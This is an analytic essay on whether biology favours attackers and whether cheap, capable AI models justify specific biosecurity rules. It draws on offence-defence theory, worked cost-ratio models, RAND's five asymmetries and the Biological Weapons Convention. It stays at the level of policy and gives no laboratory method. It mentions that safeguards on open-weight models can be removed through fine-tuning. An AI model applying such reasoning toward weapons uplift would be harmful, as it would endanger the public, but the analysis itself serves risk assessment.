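# Offence-dominant technologies and the risk of biological weapons when many people can build capable AI models

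## The argument and the terms it uses

A technology is offence-dominant if attacking with it takes far fewer resources than stopping the attack. Cryptography is an example of the reverse, because encrypting a message takes almost no computation and breaking good encryption takes a great deal. So when cheap personal computers ended the American government's near-monopoly on cryptography in the 1980s and 1990s, the public became safer. The essay *How powerful AI gets cheap* tells this history and also imagines that the same computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen. In that case, banks, governments and private citizens would have grown less secure every year, and the officials who tried to restrict the research would have been right.

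Many people who work on biosecurity think that biology resembles the imagined world more than the real one. They also expect capable AI models to become cheap and to give advice that only trained biologists could give before. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines these points into a case for government action. The essay contains almost every step of the argument that AI systems with dangerous biological abilities need rules of their own. Judging that argument requires some vocabulary from biology, arms control and machine learning.

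### Biological weapons and the treaty that bans them

A biological weapon is a bacterium, virus or other living agent, or a toxin that living things produce, that someone makes or keeps to cause harm. The definition has to include purpose because the materials and skills overlap almost entirely with those of medicine. For example, a laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine works with the same bacterium as one preparing an anthrax weapon.

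Agents differ most in whether they spread between people. Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not, so they harm only the people whom the attacker's material reaches. Sandbrink (2023) points out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that large-scale production and delivery are a crucial bottleneck for these agents. With a contagious virus, the quantity that the attacker made no longer limits the harm, because each infection can cause others. If each case leads to two more, a single infection leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round of transmission. The outbreak also grows while defenders organise their response. Chemical weapons cannot spread in this way, which is one reason why Sandbrink expects AI to raise biological risks more than chemical ones.

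The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. It bans its members from developing, making, acquiring, storing, passing on or using biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, says it binds 189 countries. Its "general purpose criterion" covers any agent or toxin, whatever its origin, of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. Because the Convention uses this criterion instead of a list of forbidden organisms, it applies to an organism designed by an AI model just as it does to anthrax. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a biosecurity competition, considers this breadth a strength but argues that new technology is still outpacing the definition.

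The Convention has no system for verifying that its members comply. Negotiators spent years in the 1990s on a binding protocol to strengthen it, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group that the members set up in 2022 is now trying again. It works by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates had formally agreed about 90 per cent of the draft report by the second day of the August session, with verification and funding among the matters still in dispute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group when it met again on 7 December 2026 that the Convention also lacks a permanent body to assess scientific developments and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

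Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, despite many commentators' fears, and CBW Events gives the Convention a major part of the credit. But that record mostly concerns states. The Convention applies to private groups only through the national laws that each member passes, and cheap AI would change the most for these groups.

### How AI models work, and two kinds that matter here

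An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training, in which software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and longest stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

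Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs far less computing power than the original training. Developers use it to make a model better at tasks such as reading X-rays and to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

The finished weights are a computer file, which matters for regulation because a file costs almost nothing to copy. A model whose developer publishes the weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune it, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove many of its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private can screen requests and cut off a suspicious customer. Once the weights are public, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

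General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from text, images and computer code and can attempt almost any task a user describes. Biological AI models learn from biological data, usually protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological properties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that one of them, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA. Such a model can propose a new protein or a whole viral genome, but it cannot explain to a beginner how to run a laboratory.

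Sandbrink drew an influential distinction between language models and biological design tools. Language models mainly lower barriers by making existing knowledge easier to find and apply, so they help less skilled people most. Biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling on what experts can do, possibly enabling them to create pathogens worse than any in nature, but are of little help to people without the training to use them.

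Sandbrink thought that controls on access could work for language models, because a few rich companies built the best ones and the users of most concern were unlikely to get round the controls. Biological tools, by contrast, came from many academic groups, usually as open-source software, and a skilled state programme would have legitimate access to them anyway. For states and other expert actors, Sandbrink thought intelligence work, stronger norms and a verification regime for the Convention were more promising.

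Agents are AI systems that plan a task and operate other software to carry it out. They now blur the distinction because they can run biological models on plain-language instructions and help build new ones. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude autonomously designed new binding proteins, and laboratory tests confirmed that the designs worked.

### The premises and what would test them

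The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Biology favours attackers.
2. AI can supply expertise that attackers have lacked.
3. The cost of building or obtaining such AI falls until many groups can afford it.
4. Some of those groups would misuse it.
5. General defences and laws arrive too slowly.

Conclusion: AI systems with dangerous biological capability need specific rules now.

The claim that **biology favours attackers** is about relative cost, so supporting it requires estimates of both what a particular attacker must spend to succeed and what a particular defender must spend to prevent it. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND, reports the RAND team's conclusion that biology now gives attackers a distinct advantage. Only access to resources still favours defenders, and that too may soon change. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration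 needs execution, not just good intentions* gives some of the reasons. A pathogen spreads, unlike a vaccine, and is cheaper to make and distribute, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. These reasons suggest that attackers have an advantage but don't show how large it is. The claim would be weaker if cheap defences worked against many pathogens at once, as cleaner indoor air might, or if investigators could reliably trace an engineered agent to the laboratory that made it.

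The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* observes that biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or more damaging in response. Cheaper tools therefore do not necessarily lead to more attacks. This evidence does not show whether offence or defence has the advantage, since attacks might be rare because defence is strong, because skill is scarce, or because hardly anyone wants to carry one out.

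The claim about **AI and expertise** assumes that a lack of skill has held back people seeking biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also ran a biological weapons programme under a researcher with a doctorate in virology, but the programme failed. Sandbrink attributes much of this failure to missing knowledge, including tacit knowledge (practical know-how that written protocols leave out), and finds similar gaps in the efforts of al-Qaeda and Iraq. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with their other resources, such as web search. A controlled trial would strongly support the claim if beginners with AI completed laboratory work that beginners with only the internet could not. Laws and treaties rule out testing whether people can make actual biological weapons,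 so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

High scores on written questions are weaker evidence of uplift, since a person can have the right answer and still fail in the lab. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but so far affects mainly digital tasks. As a precaution, Anthropic put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. It had not established that the model provided such uplift, although Amodei has since written that models may double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

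The premise about **falling cost** concerns a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability such as expert laboratory advice. *How powerful AI gets cheap* argues that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the cost of reaching any such level, even though the price of building frontier models, the most capable at a given time, has been rising. The useful data are therefore how much it costs each year to match the same test score, and how long open-weight models take to catch up with private ones. In 2023 Sandbrink wrote that this delay was often only a few months. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, inferred from Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 that many other developers would soon reach the same level, because the means of training such a system were accessible and well understood. A stall in efficiency gains would count against the premise, as would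 evidence that the dangerous skills depend on something that stays scarce, such as unpublished experimental data. Falling cost also matters only if the models that become cheap are good enough to help an attacker.

The claim that **some groups would misuse** the technology has the least evidence. Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both, because someone with the discipline to earn a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career to lose. AI would give the ability to people without that discipline. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million would release a pandemic agent if they could. If 30,000 people have the skill, the expected number with both skill and motive is 0.03. If AI puts the skill within reach of 30 million people, the expected number rises to 30, even though the proportion of people with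 the motive stays the same.

The weak point of the calculation is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody knows the true number. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the biosecurity researcher David Manheim, who thinks the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Amodei concedes that the best objection to the whole case is that months of patient work may not suit the people most inclined to violence, and that a disease may infect the person who releases it. Records of past attempts, intelligence on current groups and logs of what people ask AI models would help narrow the estimate. But past behaviour may be a poor guide if people act differently once they believe they can succeed. According to Sandbrink, al-Qaeda began to pursue anthrax seriously only after American officials had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism.

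States need separate treatment. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic interests in assessing whether countries will adopt such weapons. Better AI would not give military planners a reason to want biological weapons unless it made the weapons more predictable.

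The premise that **general defences and laws** arrive too late holds if governments and companies need longer than the adaptation buffer to pass laws, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The Convention's calendar supports the premise. In August the chair of the working group warned that anything the 2027 conference starts but does not put into effect may have to wait until 2032. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* adds that norms of this kind predate current AI and fit it poorly. But according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report of August 2026 called the risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable and set out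 nine strategies for reducing it. Managing the risk depends on safeguards that governments, scientists and companies have yet to develop, and each one they put in place before the capability spreads would weaken the premise.

Someone who accepts all five premises can still reject the conclusion, because it also assumes that specific rules would prevent more harm than they cause. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow medical research and AI development, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. Amodei would begin with transparency requirements and add targeted laws once the thresholds of risk are clearer, though he suggests that the time for such laws may be near for biological weapons. Rules for AI developers also work best while there are few enough developers to supervise. If the cost of building models falls, as the argument assumes, the number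 of developers will grow. A faster fall would make the rules more urgent, but they would also stop reaching everyone who can build a dangerous model sooner.

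## How to judge whether a technology favours attackers

The claim that biology favours attackers uses a concept that political scientists developed to explain wars between states. George Quester wrote a book on it, *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977). A year later, Robert Jervis connected it with the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because each country then has reason to strike first. When defending is easier, peaceful neighbours can all be secure with modest armies. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists the events that scholars later used the concept to explain, from the outbreak of the First World War to the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia.

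### The cost ratio

Jervis had asked how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and whether striking first brings an advantage. Later work mostly focused on the spending question. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender's forces cost $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million to defeat them, the balance is 3 to 1 and favours defence. If the attacker needs only $100,000, it is 1 to 10 and favours attack.

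*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) extends this definition to attacks that don't involve territory, such as cyberattacks. In this account, a balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The ratio is therefore meaningful only once an assessor has specified the attacker, the defender and the aim. A state laboratory full of virologists and a cult with one trained member face different costs for the same project. It also costs less to frighten a city than to start a pandemic, and less to protect one hospital than a whole country.

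The level of spending also has to be fixed, because the ratio can change with spending even when neither side's technology changes. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the half-wall. Before the Second World War, France built the fortifications of the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend them along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

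Garfinkel and Dafoe allow each side's investment to be measured in money, military capability or utility, meaning how much each side judges it is giving up. Utility is hard to measure, but for a small group it may matter more than the budget. Even if the equipment is affordable, the years of work, the chance of arrest and the danger of infection might deter nearly everyone.

### A worked case

A contest success function is a formula that relates what each side invests to how well the attacker can expect to do. A simple one is

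p = kA / (kA + D)

where p is the attacker's chance of success, A is the attacker's spending, D is the defender's spending, and k is how many dollars of defence it takes to match one dollar of attack. When k is 10 and both sides spend the same amount, the attack succeeds 10 times in 11. To hold the chance at one half, the defender needs D = kA, which is ten times what the attacker spends.

A one-half chance of a pandemic is hardly a successful defence, though. Rearranging the formula gives D = kA(1 − p)/p, which shows what a lower chance would cost. For an attacker who spends $1 million, the defender has to spend:

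| Attacker's chance of success | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $0.9 million | $9 million | $90 million |
| 1% | $9.9 million | $99 million | $990 million |

When k is 0.1, a defender needs to spend only a tenth as much as the attacker to have an even chance of stopping the attack. But a defender who can tolerate only a 1 per cent chance of failure must spend almost ten times as much as the attacker. The more harm an attack would do, the lower the chance of failure a defender can tolerate. Two assessors who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about whether it is offence-dominant because one is thinking of a pandemic and the other of a small local outbreak.

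These values of k are invented. The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that p depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, A and D, so doubling both leaves p unchanged. The Maginot Line is some evidence that real conflicts don't work this way.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show the effect of size with a model of software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose that a system contains ten flaws, and that each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender has missed:

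zero-days = A × (10 − D)/10, with A and D no higher than 10

Equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later. If each side makes one unit of effort, the attacker finds one flaw, which the defender has probably missed, so the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found). At five units each, the average rises to 2.5. At nine, it falls back to 0.9 because the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and at ten it is zero.

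Their model of a ground invasion behaves the same way. An army can attack at any of ten points, needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and can send at most one unit of force to each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to a single point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

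Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and give four conditions that together produce it. First, full defence at any one point must stop an attack there. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point with enough spending. Third, the attacker must be able to find gaps when the defender spends less than that. Fourth, the attack must do real damage if it succeeds at any point and fail if it is stopped at every point.

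Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, so on average 2.5 get through when ten are fired and 25 when a hundred are fired, even though the ship has ten times as many interceptors in the second case. Interceptors dense enough to stop every missile would get in one another's way. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides add missiles and interceptors.

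Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions can help us judge whether biology favours attackers. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for every possible agent is like a country with a very long border, because an attacker can pick an agent for which no vaccine exists. Protective equipment or cleaner air that works against many agents covers much more of that border for each dollar. The quality of such broad defences determines whether biology has a saturation point at a price governments would pay.

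The scaling result also applies to AI, which can have the same effect as extra investment by both sides. In the model, better tools for finding software flaws therefore help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws. However, if everyone's automated tools find the same flaws, fewer are left for the attacker alone, which favours defenders even early on. Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, warns in *The End-State Fallacy* (2026) against reasoning from where this process ends. Lahav argues that AI is currently increasing offensive capability in cyberspace faster than defensive capacity, whatever the long-run equilibrium.

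### Why cheap cryptography protected people

Cryptography is an example of a technology that strongly favours defenders. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all but adds almost no work to encrypting a message. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper for everyone, adding ten bits to the key multiplies the attacker's work by 1,024 and cancels the attacker's gain. In the notation of the worked case, k shrinks towards zero as keys get longer.

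Good encryption protects its user against every eavesdropper at once, so even a million more people with fast computers would add very little danger. Each person who starts to encrypt also gains protection immediately.

Cheap computing favours defenders when an attacker tries to read an intercepted message without the key. It may favour attackers who instead steal a password or break into a phone to get the message, because that contest is over software flaws. Since the balance can depend on the attacker's aim, there is good reason to distrust any statement that a whole field is offence-dominant.

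### Cheap destruction and many possible users

The opposite of cryptography is a technology that makes it easy for anyone to cause great harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have failed, because students would have guessed the secret or other countries would have found it, and no government could have removed all the glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom thinks this was lucky, since nobody knew beforehand how difficult the bomb would be to make.

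Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gives up its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global problems of coordination.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

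Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something as bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If the result is a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

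The number of attackers also matters. Suppose k is again 10, each attacker spends $1 million, and the defender spends $990 million on a system that works equally well against all of them. Each attacker then has a 1 per cent chance of success. If a hundred try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the defender would have to spend about $99.5 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. A cost ratio that looks manageable against one cult may therefore not be manageable against a hundred, even though the ratio itself is unchanged. Assuming independence may overstate the risk, since an early failure could alert the police to later attempts.

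Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. The essay's general remedy is drastic and combines far stronger policing, including real-time worldwide surveillance, with far stronger global governance. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and emphasises the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. The thought experiment about glass and batteries cannot settle the matter, because it assumes that destruction is easy, and an assessor of biology has to establish whether it is. But narrower measures can be justified without accepting the whole hypothesis. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should supply synthetic DNA, which would be worth doing if it stopped even one serious attack at a reasonable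 cost.

### Whether technologies have a balance at all

Many scholars of war think the theory rests on a mistake. Lynn-Jones lists the standard complaints, including that weapons cannot be sorted into offensive and defensive ones, that states misjudge the balance, and that other factors matter more. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) sets out the objection of "offensive realists", who think that states always seek more power because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. They point out that a government can use almost any military capability for attack or defence, and can build forces that look defensive in order to deceive.

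Blagden grants that weapons are a poor guide to intentions but defends a narrower use of the offence-defence balance. A state may have many reasons to attack, but its decision depends on whether it thinks an attack would succeed with acceptable losses. Lynn-Jones recommends that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that there are several, for the world, for each region and for each pair of rivals. Both replies apply well to biology. Knowledge of viruses can serve both attack and defence, but we can still ask how much a given group would have to spend to start an outbreak and how much a given government would have to spend to prevent it.

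Critics also say the ratio cannot be measured, so some researchers on conventional war count what they can observe, such as how many attackers die for each defender killed or each unit of territory taken. An assessor of biological risk needs similar proxies, such as a measure's cost per infection prevented, and should give a range instead of a single figure.

A harder problem for policy is that a gain for defence in one conflict can help an attacker in another. A shield against nuclear missiles is the classic case, because a country that can block retaliation can more safely strike first. In a hypothetical example from the 2026 debate over protective technology, a country fortifies its borders against a neighbour's army. A third country has secretly stockpiled a contagious weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would come back across the frontier. The fortifications remove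 that fear by keeping people from crossing. This is an objection to the cruder forms of defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up protective technologies, but it applies less when the attackers are terrorists who don't care about infecting their own side.

Even a real shift towards defence may not leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes large forces and any wars are long and destructive. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but also shorter and less destructive, so a shift from there to a moderate advantage leaves both states worse off. The prediction of less destructive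 wars does not carry over to contagious weapons, whose harm keeps growing after the attack ends.

### Whether the balance ever changes

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* supports its title with evidence from computing and war, as well as the record of biological attacks. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s without giving either hackers or their targets a decisive advantage. War deaths per capita varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

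*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that the value of what is at risk limits the losses a new weapon can cause, and that actual losses are usually much smaller because defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, so the Secret Service adopted armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carriers it saved.

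*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that deaths in war do not measure the balance between offence and defence, because a strong defence can make a war longer and bloodier, as it did between 1914 and 1918. The essay adds that a temporary advantage is enough for an attacker who can do permanent damage, and that the worst conflicts have become deadlier since 1600. A reader of the essay suggested a different cause for this trend: wars were once fought separately in each region, whereas the world wars drew in much of the planet at once.

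If defenders adapt to new technology, the history of attacks is weaker evidence about whether the technology favours attackers. Suppose that k rises from 1 to 10 and defenders respond by spending ten times as much. The formula gives attackers the same chance of success as before, so the rate of attacks would stay the same even though defence had become ten times as expensive. A large shift in the balance can therefore leave the rate of attacks unchanged, and detecting it would require looking at what defenders spend.

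Tabarrok's evidence shows that defenders have usually been able to afford protection. Whether they could do so again depends on how much it costs and how quickly the threat changes. Commenters objected that the equilibrium theory assumes countermeasures are cheap, and that defenders adapt only when the threat grows more slowly than they can respond. Presidents' bodyguards learned from attacks that each threatened one person, but a government might learn from its first engineered pandemic only after millions of deaths.

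### Questions for an assessor

Wrongly calling a technology offence-dominant can do damage too. Before 1914 European governments did not realise that machine guns and barbed wire had moved the advantage towards defence, and many leaders planned for quick offensive victories. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera came to regard such illusions of offence dominance as an urgent problem in their own right. In biology, a loud and mistaken warning could also advertise the weapon to people who had not considered it. An assessor should have answers to these questions before using the term:

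1. **Who is attacking whom, and what would count as success?** "Terrorists" is too vague. "A group of five with undergraduate training, trying to start an outbreak that spreads between countries" is specific enough to cost.
2. **What chance of failure can the defender accept?** In the worked case, moving from a 50 per cent to a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack multiplies the defender's bill by 99.
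3. **What does each side really pay?** The attacker's costs include failed attempts, time and personal danger. On the defender's side, clean air and good hospitals have benefits in ordinary years, so only part of their price belongs to biosecurity.
4. **Would the ratio change if both sides spent more?** If defenders could cover nearly every route at an affordable price, present weakness may be an argument for more investment. If they could not, the case for limiting attackers' access is stronger.
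5. **How many people could attempt the attack?** The assessor should also find out whether a single defence works against all of them or each new attacker adds to the bill.
6. **How quickly could defenders adapt, and what would they lose first?** An advantage that lasts two years matters little for car theft and a great deal for a pandemic.
7. **Who else would the defence help?** A measure that protects everyone, such as better detection of outbreaks, is less likely to embolden an aggressor than one that protects a single country's population.

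## Whether biology favours attackers

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, identifies five asymmetries between people who would cause an outbreak and people who would prevent one. Moulange considers it the most detailed study of the question so far. Four of the asymmetries favour attackers, who benefit from the speed at which pathogens spread, the low cost of making them, the number of agents to choose from and the freedom to fail. The fifth favours defenders, who have better access to knowledge, money and materials. This count does not show which side has the overall advantage, because one strong asymmetry can outweigh four weak ones.

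### The five asymmetries

A contagious pathogen copies itself, but people must discover, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine before it can help. If cases double every week, a response that starts four weeks late faces sixteen times as many cases. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024), in *The New Bioweapons*, compare COVID-19 to a penetration test, the mock attack that companies use to check their computer security, and conclude that humanity failed it. By the end of 2022, three in four Americans had caught the virus. After China dropped its "zero COVID" restrictions, more than a billion people there caught it within six weeks. Brent and colleagues think the death toll stayed fairly modest mainly because the virus was not very lethal. But the pandemic tested only the defences that governments had chosen to pay for, so their failure does not show that strong defences would be unaffordable.

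Self-copying also explains much of the difference in cost between attack and defence. An attacker needs only a small amount of a contagious agent. Defenders may need billions of vaccine doses, as well as stockpiles and trained staff. They must pay for these every year, even if no attack comes. According to Deccan Herald's *Artificial intelligence may save us or may construct viruses to kill us*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, has said that a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions would cost no more to create than one able to kill hundreds of thousands. That may be true of a contagious virus, but not of anthrax, which rarely spreads between people.

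Attackers also choose the agent, the time and the place. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* counts more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and engineered variants would add to that number. Scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, as Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. Still, most of the 1,500 do not spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic. The number of pathogens also matters much less for broad defences, such as masks, than for vaccines.

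An attacker whose experiment fails can try again, while defenders must stop every pandemic agent. Moulange adds that attackers can continue only until someone catches or deters them. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. A group that nobody stops will eventually succeed. If each failure carries a 20 per cent chance of arrest, the group's overall chance of success is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36 per cent. If the chance of arrest is 50 per cent, it falls to 18 per cent. Good police work can therefore reduce the attackers' advantage, even without a new vaccine.

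Defenders such as governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better laboratories than almost any terrorist group, and they can work openly. They can advertise for staff, order supplies under their own names and ask another laboratory why an experiment went wrong, while an attacker who does any of these things risks discovery.

The balance looks quite different for agents such as anthrax that do not spread between people:

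| Asymmetry | Contagious agent | Non-contagious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Harm keeps growing after the release | Harm stops with the people exposed |
| Cost | A small release may be enough, and defenders may have to protect everyone | More harm takes more material, and defenders can concentrate on those exposed |
| Number of threats | Favours attackers if defences work against one agent at a time | The same |
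| Tolerance of failure | One missed attack can become a global disaster | One missed attack is a local disaster, and defenders can learn from it |
| Access | Favours defenders | Favours defenders more, because attackers also need large-scale production and delivery |

The claim that biology is offence-dominant is therefore mostly a claim about contagious agents.

### The cheap virus and the billion-dollar vaccine

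People often illustrate the cost asymmetry by saying that a virus costs $100,000 and a vaccine over $1 billion. The usual source is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND report on whether chatbots help people plan attacks. According to the report, the marginal cost for a university laboratory to recreate a dangerous relative of smallpox may be as low as $100,000, whereas developing a complex vaccine against it may cost more than $1 billion. Marginal cost here means what a laboratory spends on one more project when it already has its building, equipment and trained staff.

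For the lower figure, Mouton and colleagues cite a 2017 news report in *Science* about Canadian researchers who had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. The researchers described the result as a vaccine in their own paper. The cheap attack in the comparison was therefore a possible vaccine, made by experienced virologists years before modern chatbots. The source cited for the billion-dollar figure is a 2015 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that proposed a global fund for developing vaccines. Smallpox is also an odd example because vaccines against it already exist and some governments stockpile them.

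Later versions of the claim leave out its qualifications. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the cost of "developing a new virus" at about $100,000, although inventing a virus is a different task from rebuilding a known one. The article *AI ramps up threat of low cost biological weapons* credits RAND with the claim that someone with guidance from AI could develop a biological weapon for that sum. RAND's figure was for the cost of a virus rather than a weapon, and it did not involve AI.

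Taken at face value, the comparison gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1, but this falls once the attacker's other costs and the defender's other benefits are included. In the table below, all figures except the two original prices are invented. The table assumes that one attempt in ten succeeds, that the attacker must spend $5 million on premises, equipment and salaries, and that nine-tenths of the vaccine's value comes from protection against natural outbreaks.

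| What the comparison includes | Attacker | Defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original prices | $0.1 million | $1 billion | 10,000 to 1 |
| Ten attempts for each success | $1 million | $1 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| Premises, equipment and salaries as well | $6 million | $1 billion | 167 to 1 |
| Only the biosecurity share of the vaccine | $6 million | $100 million | 17 to 1 |

Biosecurity's share of the cost could even be zero. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations* (2023) examines a plan to build enough capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world's population against a new virus within six months. The plan's expected benefits exceed its costs by an estimated $735 billion in present value. If the estimate is right, governments should build the capacity even if nobody ever attacks, and protection against attackers would add nothing to the cost.

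Vaccines may also cost less than the comparison assumes. PreventionWeb's *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases* puts the minimum cost of developing at least one vaccine against each of 11 diseases that could cause pandemics at $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. That is roughly $250 million to $340 million per disease. The 2003 SARS outbreak alone cost $54 billion.

Defences against natural and deliberate outbreaks overlap most when they use methods that scientists can adapt to many diseases, such as mRNA vaccines. An article on the national security website War on the Rocks (2026) urges the Pentagon to prioritise mRNA manufacturing for biodefence, though its author co-founded an organisation that promotes the technology. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, distrust shared spending, arguing that officials who treat natural outbreaks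 and attacks as one problem neglect the attacks and hope that public health programmes will cope with both. Their objection is strongest for agents that rarely cause natural disease, since public health officials have little reason to spend money on them.

Other corrections raise the ratio again. Defenders must pay to make and deliver vaccines as well as to develop them. At PreventionWeb's prices, developing a vaccine for each of 1,500 pathogens would cost about $380 billion to $500 billion, and an attacker might still use a new pathogen. The attacker's cost advantage is therefore very large if defenders rely on a separate vaccine for every threat, but much smaller if they rely on measures that are worth having anyway.

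### What past programmes achieved

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to biological attacks. Biology is cheap, yet very few successful attacks are on record, and the best-known programmes differed greatly in resources.

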